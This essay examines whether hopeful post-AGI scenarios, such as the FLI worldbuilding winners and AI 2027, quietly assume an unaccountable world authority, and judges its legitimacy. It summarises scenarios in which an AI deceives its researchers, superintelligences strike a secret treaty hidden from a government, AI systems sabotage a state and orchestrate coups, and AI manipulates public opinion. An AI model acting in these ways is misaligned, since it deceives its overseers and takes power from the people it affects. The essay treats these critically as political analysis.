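# World government taken for granted in hopeful post-AGI scenarios, and whether it would be legitimate

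## What world government, superintelligence and legitimacy mean

World government is the idea that one political authority should govern all of humankind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) recounts how kings, popes and philosophers have proposed versions of it since ancient times. Writers who imagine a good future with advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often describe lasting peace, shared wealth and machines that stay safe everywhere. These results seem to require an authority able to overrule every state, but the writers often don't mention one.

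Take one of the twelve futures in the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, as condensed by Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*. In the "Libertarian Utopia", humans, cyborgs, superintelligent machines and uploads (human minds running on computers) "coexist peacefully thanks to property rights". So war is over. But a property right is worth only as much as whatever stops the neighbours from taking the property, and in this world some of the neighbours are vastly cleverer than others. Conn's one-line summary has no court or police force in it that could hold a superintelligence to a boundary. (The same list has a "Benevolent Dictator", in which everybody knows that an AI runs society and enforces strict rules. One may dislike that future, but at least it is clear who is in charge.)

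The philosopher Nick Bostrom passes over the matter just as quickly in *Deep Utopia* (2024). He supposes that people develop superintelligence safely and "govern it well", and then asks what human beings would live for. He can fairly leave the politics out because his question is about meaning, but a reader who wants to know whether to hope for that world has to consider them.

### From AGI to a singleton

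Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people can do. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at virtually every task. The difference matters politically because AGI could do the work of a government ministry, but a superintelligence could also outwit the officials running it. A scenario is a dated or detailed description of a possible future, whether its writer offers it as a forecast, a recommendation or fiction.

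A world authority is any body, human or machine, that can make binding decisions for the whole world on some matters and enforce them against unwilling states. A world government is a world authority with general powers to make, apply and enforce law. An inspectorate that could shut down any data centre in any country, but had no say over taxes or marriage, would be a world authority but not a world government. Most existing international bodies are neither. Buchanan and Keohane (2006) observe in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* that bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) issue rules and attach consequences to breaking them, but do not try to monopolise legitimate violence, and need states' consent for their design and major actions.

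*Singleton* is a broader term than any of these. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) takes the word from set theory, where it means a set with one member, and uses it for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. It could also exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. It need not use these abilities, so an agency that could redraw every border on Earth but leaves them all alone is still a singleton.

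A democratic world republic could fit the definition, with the inhabitants or their elected representatives setting its goals. So could a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine strong enough that no other entity could thwart its plans. Bostrom adds that such a machine might stay almost entirely out of sight, enforcing a few background conditions such as security while people went about their business. A peaceful scenario with no visible government might therefore still include such a machine.

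One of Bostrom's examples of a singleton has no ruler. It is a moral code that tells its followers to treat each other better than outsiders. While few people follow the code, an outsider loses little by ignoring it. Once enough people follow it, and can check on one another and enforce compliance, outsiders get worse terms from nearly everyone and have a selfish reason to join. Each new member makes life a little worse for those still outside, until everyone has joined. Bostrom counts the code as a singleton if it prescribes enough to steer all of world society toward goals. He also counts a world in which all advanced cultures have come to share the same basic values.

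Calling a code an agency is a stretch, and Bostrom grants that he uses the word broadly. But his broad definition shows how an order could bind everyone without a central government. Someone who knows only that a singleton exists therefore knows almost nothing about whom to petition or vote out.

The concepts of world government and singleton therefore overlap but are not identical. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach, and the moral code is a singleton but not a government. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that Earth-originating life will eventually form a singleton of some kind. He based this partly on the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international organisations. The trend is suggestive, but nobody has yet taken the last step of putting something above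 the strongest states.

### Power, authority and the right to rule

A singleton has power by definition. Whether it has any business ruling is another matter.

Power is the ability to make people do something regardless of what they think about it. Authority also involves a claim that one's instructions give others a reason to act. A man who parks his truck across a narrow lane has power over everyone who wants to drive down it, but he doesn't claim that they have a reason to obey him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) gives the example of a teacher who expects her students to do their homework because she set it, not because each of them has decided it is worth doing. When people generally go along with such a claim, philosophers call the authority effective or *de facto*.

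Legitimacy is the right to rule. Buchanan and Keohane take it to mean that an institution's agents are morally justified in making rules and trying to secure compliance, and that the people under the rules have moral reasons to comply, or at least not to interfere, whatever a particular rule requires. In their example, a club member who has agreed to follow the club's rules has a reason to follow the one about guests even if she thinks it silly.

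Perceived legitimacy is the belief of the governed that an authority has this right. For example, a man in a reflective vest might wave cars into a field on the day of a fair and take five pounds from each driver. The drivers pay because they assume he works for the farmer. If he actually works for nobody, he has perceived legitimacy but no legitimacy. A survey would find that nearly all the drivers accept him, but it would not help settle whether he had a right to the money.

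Social scientists still have good reasons to study whether people believe an authority is legitimate. The sociologist Max Weber defined legitimacy by this belief, because faith in a social order makes people's behaviour more stable than self-interest or habit does. Buchanan and Keohane also think that international institutions will thrive only if democratic publics view them as legitimate. But they point out that people who argue over whether the WTO is legitimate are arguing about whether it has the right to rule, and counting how many people believe it does would not settle that. Advanced technology makes the distinction between perceived legitimacy and the right to rule clearer. Bostrom lists mind control among the technologies that might keep a singleton stable for ever, and an authority that can shape beliefs can make people see it as legitimate even if it has no right to rule.

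Legitimacy also differs from justice, which matters here because hopeful scenarios are full of good outcomes. For the philosopher Philip Pettit, a state is just if the social order it imposes promotes its citizens' freedom, and legitimate if it imposes that order in an appropriate way, so a just state could lack the right to rule. John Rawls held that just institutions are always legitimate, though legitimate ones may be unjust. If a scenario did show just institutions, they would therefore be legitimate on Rawls's view, but on Pettit's the reader would still have to ask how they came about. Under either view, the fact that everyone is rich is not enough to establish a right to rule. Thomas Hobbes, writing in 1651, would have found this concern misplaced, because he thought that protecting the subjects was enough to make a sovereign legitimate.

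Philosophers disagree about how much a right to rule includes. On the weakest reading in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), a ruler is justified in giving orders and enforcing them, even if nobody has a duty to obey. A stronger reading gives the ruler the power to create duties. On this reading, a state that sets a speed limit of 55 miles an hour gives drivers a duty to keep to it and a duty not to obstruct its enforcement. The strongest reading combines the two and adds that subjects owe it to the ruler to fulfil those duties. Buchanan and Keohane think the strongest reading is too demanding a standard for today's global institutions, because those institutions generally do not use coercion. That reason would not apply to a world authority that can disarm a country.

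Even gentle rule can be domination, which means being subject to another's unchecked power to interfere, whether or not that power is ever used. Bostrom's unseen machine would dominate everyone even while it left them in peace for a thousand years.

### Why one refusal can be enough

Hopeful scenarios tend toward a world authority because some good outcomes need everybody's cooperation. A single attacker can start a war, and a single laboratory can release a superintelligence that nobody controls, however careful the others are. Sharing the gains from AI doesn't require every state to take part, since a poor state's refusal would take almost nothing away from the others, but there may not be much to share if the state with the best AI keeps its proceeds.

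A ban on superintelligence is less likely to hold as more states become able to build one. Suppose ten states could each do so, and each has a 95 per cent chance of keeping to the ban for a decade. If their choices are independent, the chance that all ten keep to it is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 per cent.

Dante argued in a treatise written around 1310 that when two equal rulers quarrel, there must be a third party whose wider jurisdiction covers them both. He wanted a universal monarch as the supreme judge. A small game shows the purpose of the third party. States A and B each choose whether to restrain their work on superintelligence or to race ahead. The numbers are illustrative, with higher being better and A's result listed first.

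| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by racing. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and each gets 1, although each would have gotten 3 if both had restrained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises alone do not help, because each state gains by breaking its promise whatever the other does.

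If an authority catches a racing state with probability *q* and imposes a penalty *F*, racing brings 4 − *qF* against a state that restrains itself and 1 − *qF* against one that races, while restraint still brings 3 and 0. Restraint is the better choice in both cases when *qF* is greater than 1. An authority that catches half the racing states needs a penalty above 2, and one that catches a tenth needs a penalty above 10.

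That authority need not be a giant state with its own army. In 1713 the Abbé de Saint-Pierre proposed a permanent congress of European rulers that would judge their disputes, with every member obliged to take up arms against any that defied it. His plan raises the question of who would punish a member that refused to fight.

States often cooperate without anyone above them. Even Hobbes, the theorist of the absolute sovereign, did not think that states needed one, and he held that leagues between them could be lawful and "profitable for the time they last". Some anarchist philosophers go further and argue that political authority gets in the way of better solutions to collective problems. The sceptics have a good argument if the game is repeated. Suppose A and B play it every year, and each threatens to race in every later year if the other races once. A state that cheats gains 1 this year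 (4 instead of 3) and loses 2 in each later year (1 instead of 3). The threat is enough to deter even fairly impatient states from racing, as long as each values next year at least a third as much as this one.

But the threat works only if the rival can still carry it out the next year. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a working note from a research organisation, discusses a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world. If a state can get that lead by racing alone, it may collect 4 every year while its rival is unable to respond, and restraint is not the better choice however patient the state is. A penalty imposed after the race fails for the same reason. The authority has to stop the racer before it gains that advantage, so it has to remain stronger than any state that might race. This is very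 nearly the first power in Bostrom's definition.

The dilemma also depends heavily on the 4 assigned to racing alone. If a state that races alone is likely to lose control of what it builds, the prize might be worth only 2. Then A does best to restrain itself if it expects B to (3 against 2), and to race if it expects B to race (1 against 0). The two states would then need reliable evidence about each other, which inspectors with no power to overrule anyone might supply. This might allow peace without a world authority, but only if every capable government sees the danger. If even one is confident of controlling its machine, it will still value racing alone at 4, and the dilemma will return.

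Refusal might produce a world authority anyway. Forethought describes how the first project to build AGI could become a *de facto* world government. The project's board would decide whom the AGI obeys. If AGI then led quickly to superintelligence, the project might be able to disarm every other military power and prevent rivals from building their own superintelligence. Forethought acknowledges that this is speculative, and it depends on progress being very fast, sustained and concentrated in one place. If competitors soon caught up, the project would not gain this power. But if Forethought is right about the mechanism, the outcome that gives the lone racer a 4 is itself a way of founding a world authority. Bostrom had already suggested that a singleton people set up beforehand could share the benefits more fairly than one that grows out of a single group's technological lead.

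### Seven questions about the authority

A reader can put these questions to any scenario in which the peace seems to hold by itself.

1. Does the scenario depend on a world authority that its writer does not mention?
2. What was the authority's founding, meaning the events and procedures by which it first acquired its power and its claim to obedience?
3. Who makes its decisions, and who can overrule or remove them?
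4. What would keep it from becoming the despotism that Immanuel Kant expected of a universal monarchy?
5. Have the people it governs consented to it, in any sense of the word that carries weight?
6. If a superintelligence ruled well enough, could good rule take the place of consent?
7. What happens to non-members, the states and peoples that have not joined the arrangement on which the authority rests?

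## Finding the authority a scenario does not mention

Writers usually describe a happy result without saying what would maintain it, though few hide a world authority on purpose. The reader therefore has to work backwards from the result to whatever could produce it.

### Working backwards

The reader can start by listing every result that the writer claims will be both worldwide and permanent. If Norway never goes to war again, that is permanent but local, and Norway might manage it alone. Avoiding a major war until 2045 would be worldwide but temporary, and the world might manage it by luck. If the chance of a major war is 2 per cent in any year, the world has about a 63 per cent chance of getting from 2022 to 2045 without one, even with no world authority. Over a century the chance drops to 13 per cent, and over five centuries to about 1 in 24,000. So permanent peace needs something that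 pushes the yearly risk close to zero, and the reader can ask what that is.

It helps to underline verbs with no stated actor. "Weapons were abolished" and "the gains are shared" are typical phrases that omit an authority.

The next step is to ask, for each result on the list, what happens if a state refuses and is capable of spoiling the result for everyone else. Suppose a scenario says that "by 2041 every large data centre runs only certified models, and a levy on them pays everybody on Earth an income." A nuclear-armed state with its own chip factories might refuse because its generals think the certificates are a trick to keep them behind. It turns the certifiers away and withholds its levy. If the writer's world carries on as before, either the refusal didn't matter or somebody did something about it. The missing levy may not matter much, but the uncertified models do, because one of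 them could be a superintelligence that nobody controls. So somebody has to get into that state's data centres despite the generals' objections.

The last step is to check the scenario for five powers:

- to inspect any laboratory, data centre or weapons site, including one whose government wants the visitors out;
- to disarm a state that would rather keep its weapons;
- to forbid a line of research everywhere, whether by law, by control of the chips or by some other means;
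- to redistribute wealth from one country to people in another, when the first country can't decline;
- to settle disputes finally, so that no state remains the judge of its own case.

Each of these powers applies even to those who do not consent to it. An inspector who comes only by invitation and leaves when the host asks does not have the first one. The powers also depend on each other. Nobody can enforce a ban on research without finding out who is doing it, and inspecting a site that an army defends requires a stronger force. A body that holds even one of these powers over every state is a world authority on that matter, and a body with all five would be hard to tell apart from a world government.

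The reader then labels the holder of each power. The holder is *named* if the writer says who has the power. It is *implied* if the writer doesn't say who, but somebody evidently uses the power or some result needs it. Otherwise it is *absent*.

### A contest that began with the peace

A contest run by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, provides a good set of hopeful worlds to try this on. In 2022 the institute offered prizes for visions of a future with AGI that people could both believe in and want. According to the institute's *Worldbuilding competition*, 144 teams from 44 countries took part and 20 became finalists.

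The Future of Life Institute's *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes* lists seven ground rules that entrants had to accept. The year is 2045. AGI has existed for at least five years. AI is transforming the world sector by sector. The US, the EU and China have kept a steady, if uneasy, balance of power. India, Africa and South America are rising quickly. There has been no major war or other global disaster. The world is not a dystopia, and people have good reason to be hopeful about the future.

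So the institute set peace as a condition in advance, but it also asked entrants to explain it. One of its fourteen written questions was how the entrant's world had avoided "major AI/AGI arms races and wars", and three weeks into the contest the institute added a note saying that the rules were meant to make people work that out. Entrants had fewer than 250 words to answer, and none of the fourteen questions was about who could make a state comply or who had agreed to the arrangement. The institute allowed 500 words on where decision-making power lies, but it meant national power within the US, the EU and China.

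The organisers also ruled out the most direct answer, a world government. Anthony Aguirre, one of them, explains in the Future of Life Institute's *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI’s Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) that 2045 would have neither "one world government" nor a patchwork of tiny powers. He wanted most of the world to stay familiar so that AI would be the one big change. He admitted to some tension between such powerful technology and an ordinary political map, and left entrants to resolve it.

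Some early readers thought nobody could resolve it. One commenter under the Future of Life Institute's announcement expected superintelligence within a couple of years of AGI, and power in fewer hands by then, so that no story could obey the rules and still be plausible. Another found it strange to have to assume that AGI would upset nobody's position. One of the organisers replied that he had wanted a world that was "interesting (AGI) but not too interesting". He added that a rapid takeoff was not guaranteed, since forecasters on the website Metaculus then gave about a 20 per cent chance that it would take more than 60 months. That is a fair defence of the rule as a possibility. It also means that, on the organiser's own number, the quiet five years were the less likely case. (A third commenter pointed out that "AGI" is vague enough to let an entrant start the clock early.)

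This matters for the search because the five years after AGI could be quiet either because progress was slow or because somebody was holding it back. An entrant who chose the second explanation needed somebody strong enough to restrain the US and China, even though the rules allowed no government above them.

### Two winning worlds

In the Future of Life Institute's podcast series *Imagine A World* (2023), contest winners explain the eight worlds they created. First prize went to *To Light*, by Mako Yass, who has a background in programming and analytic philosophy. In the episode on life extension, he says he entered mainly because other people kept saying that nobody could meet the rules.

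By 2045 in his world, dove-shaped drones hand out free sachets of Brightmoss, a living drug designed by AI that cures most diseases and greatly lengthens life. Anyone can move their mind into a sturdier form and live indefinitely. Some people build huge structures around the sun. Every human holds an equal share of all the resources within humanity's reach. Earlier, during a dangerous period, researchers learn to read an AI system's real predictions about what will happen after its release. In the host's example, a team reports that a new system predicts humans will be extinct within 50 years. The fright leads to a global alliance, the Allied World for Strong Artificial Intelligence, whose members meet in secure virtual spaces and build a safe AGI.

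If a government refuses the medicine, its own people die younger and nobody else is worse off. Yass leaves such holdouts alone, although his characters keep trying to persuade them, so this result needs almost no authority. The exception is an "initial illegal distribution" of the drug, which Yass mentions under a post by a fellow contestant, Wagner, in *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest*, and which means that somebody broke a law by handing out the drug and got away with it.

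The alliance is a harder case. Suppose a state with its own chips decides that the alarming test is a bluff and carries on alone. Yass relies on fear and virtual-reality glasses to prevent this. By 2037 in his scenario, the average user spends almost 90 per cent of the waking day in virtual reality, wearing glasses no bulkier than ordinary ones, and meets people from other organisations as easily as colleagues. On how anyone would run an arms race in those conditions, Yass writes, "I don't know. Maybe it's impossible." That may be right, but a government that wants a secret laboratory can forbid its staff to wear the glasses. Fear is enough only if every capable government feels it. If one doesn't, the alliance has to inspect that government's laboratories and stop the work.

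Yass says he doesn't know how equal shares would work. He wants to redistribute wealth from scratch, and hopes that first-rate financial advice for everybody would keep the distribution fair afterwards. Under equal shares, a country with 5 per cent of the world's people and 25 per cent of its wealth would be left with 5 per cent of the wealth. If total wealth grew more than fivefold, the country would still end up richer than before, and its voters might not mind. But keeping its 25 per cent would make it five times as rich as equal shares would, and a state strong enough to keep that share would need some reason to give it up.

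Near the end of the Future of Life Institute's interview, Yass describes what may be the missing authority. He says people give the AI control, and if it really has their interests at heart, it "hands the control right back". So for some period, perhaps a short one, a single machine controls everything, which makes it a singleton. Yass means the machine to return control to humanity, but humanity has no institution that could receive it.

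*Hall of Mirrors*, a third-prize winner by Michael Vassar with Matija Franklin and Bryce Hidysmith, describes a much less cheerful world, though daily life there is comfortable. DeepMind keeps the only AGI under such strict quarantine that it screens the people who hear the music the AGI composes and monitors them afterwards. Governments have grown weak. In America, Microsoft, Amazon, Tesla and Walmart are nearly the only organizations still able to act on a large scale, and most people live inside media bubbles that ordinary AI systems maintain for them.

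Vassar's scenario has almost no permanent results. He tells the host of the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* episode on fractured reality that his world is very unstable because it has even one AGI in it, and that sooner or later people will need a more permanent solution. Since he doesn't claim that the peace will last, he doesn't need to say who would keep it.

The scenario does need to explain why nobody else builds an AGI, since China has money and presumably ambitions. Vassar's explanation is that most people can't tell AGI from the AI they already have, and that the bubbles add up to a relatively benign "global mind control system" which also keeps people from pursuing AGI. This amounts to a worldwide ban on a line of research that no parliament passed and that the people under it don't know exists.

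### The five powers in four worlds

The table includes two more winners. Wagner's own entry is *Peace Through Prophecy*. In Wagner's summary, governments become wiser by using tools such as prediction markets (where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts), see the danger of misaligned AI, and agree on a plan. In the full story, this happens only after American and Chinese military AI systems nearly turn a misunderstanding into war in 2038. Two years later the superpowers adopt the Delhi Accords, which merge the leading AI projects into one international effort, suppress advanced research outside it and control the supply of chips. The remaining row is *Core Central*, in which one AI system helps run every government.

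The table gives this report's interpretation of what the scenarios' makers say in interviews and summaries. A full contest entry may name a holder of authority that the interviews and summaries leave out. "Unclear" marks a cell that is too uncertain to judge.

| World | Inspect | Disarm | Forbid research | Redistribute wealth | Settle disputes finally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *To Light* | implied: AI systems face tests before release | absent | implied: a global alliance builds the AGI | implied: someone assigns equal shares | implied: a machine, until it returns control |
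| *Core Central* | named: a UN alignment agency | absent | implied: no rival AGI | implied: the system works to reduce inequality | named: the central AI |
| *Peace Through Prophecy* | implied: chip controls need checking | unclear | implied: the Accords suppress outside work | unclear | unclear |
| *Hall of Mirrors* | absent | absent | implied: media bubbles discourage it | absent: inequality remains | absent |

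Of the twenty cells, two have a named holder, nine have an implied one, six have none, and three are unclear. Another reader could reasonably classify a few of them differently. For instance, the machine that settles disputes in *To Light* is inferred from one remark.

The research column varies least across the four worlds. Each world depends on somebody or something to stop rival projects, but none of the makers says who would stop the projects of a state that objected. No world clearly gives anyone authority over disarmament, and none obviously needs to, since the rules already gave everyone a balance of power.

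Four worlds out of 144 entries are a small sample, and judges picked them for being attractive as well as believable. The rules also required entrants to do without a world government, which made them likely to assign its work elsewhere. That so few worlds name who holds this authority is therefore weak evidence about how people imagine the future when they can choose freely. It is better evidence that the work still needs doing without a world government. The ban on rivals in Vassar's story may be an exception. His best guess is that AGI will really come much more slowly than it does in the story, and if he is right, the ban may be unnecessary for a long time.

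### Two ways of getting it wrong

Readers who have just learned to look for hidden governments will find too many of them, usually because they assume that if a result is good and widespread, somebody must be enforcing it.

Deterrence may be enough to keep the peace without a world government. Three powers that can each badly hurt the others might well avoid a major war until 2045, which is all the contest required. An ordinary treaty may also be enough if each party gains more by keeping it year after year than by cheating once. In *Peace Through Prophecy*, two governments on the verge of war avoid it by talking to each other. Sometimes what looks like a function of government has another explanation. In *Computing Counsel*, another prizewinner in the series, corporations try to take their competitors' wealth and pass it to their own customers, as the Future of Life Institute describes it.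 Wealth is redistributed through competition, without taxation.

A hegemon, a state much stronger than the rest, is harder to classify. It may make wars rare by keeping the sea lanes open and protecting its allies, without anyone making rules for the whole world. But if it can close a laboratory in any country over that country's objection, it is a world authority on that matter, even if it calls this foreign policy.

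A reader who thinks a scenario implies an authority can test this by asking whether something the writer included could do the authority's job. If deterrence, self-interest or a treaty with willing parties could, the reader invented the authority.

The opposite mistake is to miss an authority because it has a modest, apolitical name such as "protocol". Suppose that every advanced chip checks for a licence, signed with a secret key, before it will start a large training run. Whoever holds the key can stop research in any country that depends on the chips by refusing to sign, and a state can escape only by making its own chips. Readers can look for such an authority by asking who can change the protocol and what happens to a user who is shut out.

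"Platform" works in much the same way. The series includes a world of digital nations that have no territory and so have to run on somebody's servers. The host has little hold over a nation's citizens if they can move it elsewhere as easily as they would change telephone companies, but a sole host can abolish the nation by shutting down its servers.

"Coordination" is the most ambiguous of these words, because it covers both friends agreeing where to have dinner and a cartel punishing a member. A group is only coordinating if, when a member stops taking part, the rest carry on without it. The parties to the Delhi Accords suppress research outside the official project, so they would probably try to stop a state that quit and built its own AGI. A label can also overstate how much authority there is. The host of the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* episode on centralisation calls *Core Central*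 a single world government, but one of its makers says that the vote on a merger is still to come, and the team's summary in CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) describes an "overseer", though the five powers are the same under each description.

Vassar's media bubbles are harder to classify. They restrain the whole world, but there may be no key-holder or host behind them, only many companies each trying to keep its customers' attention. If so, the bubbles are not a world authority under this report's definition, because nobody is in charge of the whole system. People living under it are still no freer, and they have nobody to complain to.

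### Whether a story has to say

One may object that this criticism is unfair to stories, since a novelist can send a character across London without explaining the sewers. The contest's entrants had two stories of at most 1,000 words each, thirteen answers of under 250 words and one of up to 500. With about 5,750 words and a timeline to cover 23 years of a planet's history, they had to leave things out. Vassar says in the Future of Life Institute's interview that he was to some degree "just trying to show a picture", because a story like his can do no more.

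Most omissions from a scenario are reasonable. A writer shouldn't be faulted for leaving out the world's fisheries policy, for example.

But leaving something out works only because readers fill the gap from the world they know. The London novelist can skip the sewers because readers know London has them. When a writer skips the enforcement of a worldwide ban on dangerous AI, readers who fill the gap the same way will assume today's arrangements, under which no one can overrule a nuclear-armed state, so the ban could not be enforced worldwide. Vassar accepts something close to this standard, since he goes on to say that he wanted the pieces of his picture to make political and economic sense and to fit together.

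How much the omission matters also depends on what the reader wants the story for. Someone who wants entertainment, or a clearer sense of what to hope for, can ignore the question of enforcement. But in the Future of Life Institute's announcement, the organisers hoped that the answers on arms races and on keeping AGI safe would point to policies they could investigate and perhaps advocate, and nobody can advocate a peace without knowing what produces it. After winning, Yass also asked for honest depictions of the geopolitics that gets in the way of cooperation, because how things work is usually "a lot dirtier than you want to believe".

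Stories may be better than treatises at revealing an authority that a scenario does not mention. Aguirre argues on the Future of Life Institute's podcast that imagining a day in someone's life forces a writer to answer questions that are easy to skip when thinking abstractly. If a character gets into a self-driving car, the writer has to decide who owns it and whether it spies on the passenger. Similarly, one of the doves carrying sachets of medicine in *To Light* will eventually cross a border. Either the government below gave it permission to land or could not stop it, and a storyteller can say which in about one sentence.

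## Checking how the authority came to power

Two scenarios can both end in 2045 with inspectors free to enter every data centre on Earth. In one, governments signed a treaty after arguing over it for six years. In the other, a laboratory disarmed the world's armies over a weekend and then hired the inspectors. On Pettit's view this difference matters a great deal, though it may not matter to someone who judges rulers only by results. The inspectors' conduct in 2045 won't show which of these happened.

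In most scenarios, a world authority arises in one of three ways: the leading AI project grows into a government, AI helps to overturn governments whose successors then join a federation, or states make a treaty. Writers tend to leave out the moment when somebody could have said no.

### A government that nobody founded

In Forethought's note on AGI and world government, William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar assume that alignment is achievable, meaning that engineers can get an AI system to pursue the goals they intend. The project that builds the first AGI then has to choose those goals and write them into a constitution or model specification, a document describing how the system should behave. No such document covers every case, and people will eventually want to change it. The obvious body to settle unclear cases and approve changes is the project's governing board, so by default the board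 controls the AGI and the later systems that the project builds.

An intelligence explosion then follows, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI until the project has superintelligence. The board still makes the final decisions, but they now cover far more. MacAskill and Hadshar think such a project might disarm its rivals, automate over 99 per cent of the economy, raise an army very rapidly and seize the resources of space. These powers would amount to a decisive strategic advantage. The project could still give power away, for instance by publishing the model or handing it to political leaders, "but that would be the project's choice".

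Suppose the board has nine members and a quorum of five. One March they vote by three to two to let their system give medical advice. The following March, under the same rules of procedure, they vote by three to two that France may not keep its nuclear weapons. Nobody founded a world government in between, or staged a coup, or even amended the rules. (Something like this has happened before, at a gentler pace. English merchants received a royal charter to trade with the East in 1600, and by 1765 their company had the right to collect the taxes of Bengal.)

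The argument holds only if AI progress is fast and sustained, the AI obeys the board, the project does not depend on outsiders, and nobody who is powerful today steps in before it is too late. A foreign chip supplier that could stop deliveries, for example, would have some say in what happens. If a reader gives each of these four conditions a 60 per cent chance and they are unrelated, the chance that all of them hold is 0.6 to the fourth power, or about 13 per cent. The true figure implied by these guesses is somewhat higher, because the conditions are surely related. Fast progress, for instance, leaves less time to interfere. A reader can therefore find every step likely and the conclusion unlikely, and still think that a one-in-eight chance of an accidental world government deserves attention.

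The chance also depends on who runs the project. Forethought considers a private company the least likely to end up ruling the world, because its own government has far more force, can monitor it and can take it over. A national project has no government above it, though other countries could threaten war or withhold parts needed to make chips until they got access to the model. A consortium of governments would be even harder to stop, because it would have more military strength, might contain the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer rivals outside.

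This is awkward because MacAskill and Hadshar would also prefer a consortium if the first project may turn into a government. They want several democracies to run it, with fixed, weighted votes, so that the others can resist if one of them turns authoritarian. That makes sense as protection for the members, but outsiders could do less about a consortium than about any other kind of project, even though it has the best claim to be a shared one.

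The closest MacAskill and Hadshar come to a founding is proposing that the members agree at the start to treat their arrangement as interim and renegotiate it after a set number of years. Their precedent is Intelsat, the international satellite consortium, which began in 1964 under interim agreements that its members replaced in 1973. They reason that people will design a better world government after more thought and with AI to help them, which is probably right. But Intelsat's members still needed one another in 1973, and a coalition majority with a superintelligence might not need anybody when the deadline came. The members could write the date into the AI's constitution, so that the system stopped taking the board's orders after it. That only works if the board cannot delete the clause, so someone outside the board would have to hold a veto over amendments from the first day.

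An authority could also come to power unannounced without an intelligence explosion. In his opinion piece *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* (2026), James Görgen, a Brazilian government adviser, complains that the United States is building its AI governance "with no treaty, no charter, and no vote". One of his examples is a proposal by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, for a Washington-led forum that would set global standards and make access to the technology conditional on following them. If every economy came to depend on that technology, governments would be obeying rules that none of their parliaments had ratified.

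### Coups first, then a federation

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month forecast that the AI Futures Project, a research group, published in April 2025. In the darker of its two endings, an AI kills everyone. The hopeful "slowdown" ending includes a world government.

*AI 2027* follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company with the most advanced AI, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In 2027 researchers find evidence that OpenBrain's best system has been lying to them, and the committee in charge votes 6–4 to slow down. If two members had voted the other way, everyone would have died. The President shuts down the AGI projects of the five trailing American companies and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain. An enlarged Oversight Committee then takes formal control of the AI. It has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President, so at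 most twenty people, or one for every 400 million on Earth.

By April 2028 the committee has a superintelligence, Safer-4, that appears to do as it is told. In July the Chinese system, DeepCent-2, offers Safer-4 a deal without its government's knowledge. DeepCent-2 doesn't care about China and mostly wants resources in space. The two AIs agree on a secret treaty and draft a decoy for the public. They design a third AI, Consensus-1, whose overriding purpose is to enforce their terms, and chips that can run only Consensus-1. America and China replace their old chips with the new ones. The White House gets a full account of the bargain, but Beijing hears only about the decoy. The public in both countries is delighted with the decoy treaty.

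Around 2030, pro-democracy protests spread across China, and the government's own AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress them. A "magnificently orchestrated, bloodless, and drone-assisted coup" follows, and then elections. The superintelligences have planned this for years. Similar events happen in other countries. Countries then join "a highly-federalized world government under United Nations branding but obvious U.S. control", and the scenario moves on in the next sentence to people launching rockets.

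The founding of the world government takes up one sentence. Readers never learn who drafted its constitution, whether any country held a vote on joining, or whether any country declined. The word "join" implies a free choice, but a country could also join under threat. Suppose a prime minister has the accession papers on her desk in 2030. She has watched other governments fall to coups that no army could prevent, and her guests from Washington have brought the software that planned them. She might sign sincerely, but nobody could tell that from her signature.

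The coup can be partly defended as a change of government in China, but that defence doesn't extend to the federation. The Chinese government that falls had never faced a free national election, so the coup takes away no consent that the Chinese people had given. They protest first and vote afterwards, and a ruler who wins a fair election has a better claim than the one he replaces. I would accept much of that as an argument about who should govern China. But Chinese voters in the story only choose a government for China. They don't vote on whether the United States should control a body above it.

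The elections also need scrutiny. When the committee releases a smaller superhuman system to the American public in 2028, it secretly instructs the system to improve people's feelings about AI. Later, the AI's skill at public relations eases much of the dissent. If similar AI also shapes opinion during the Chinese elections, a large majority for the winners would be good evidence only of perceived legitimacy.

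*AI 2027* is open about all of this. It calls the scenario "a forecast, not a recommendation", does not endorse many of the actions in this ending, and says that the ending rests on optimistic assumptions about alignment. Its own summary labels the ending "OpenBrain Committee takeover". It also asks who rules the future. The committee either gives up its power or uses the AI to subvert democracy, and *AI 2027* considers both plausible. It says the members most likely settle the matter among themselves back in 2028, though outsiders may not find out for years.

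If that is right, the authority that countries join in 2030 was really founded two years earlier in a committee room. Even the better outcome, in which control spreads from the committee to Congress and perhaps ends up "returning fully to the public", does little for those countries. Power can only return to people who had it before, so "the public" presumably means the American public. A farmer in Bihar would live under a kinder world government but have no more say in how it is run.

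### Who could found it properly

Philosophers have long argued about whether a founding can be entirely fair, and the difficulty is real, so simply writing a fair vote into the start of a scenario may not solve the problem.

Jean-Jacques Rousseau describes half of it in *The Social Contract* (1762). People learn to care about the common good by living under good laws, so a people without such laws lacks the public spirit it would need to choose them. Rousseau's solution is a lawgiver, a person of extraordinary wisdom who drafts the constitution but holds no office and cannot enact laws, which only the people can do. The lawgiver can't force the people to agree, and they can't yet follow his reasons, so he tells them that the laws come from the gods.

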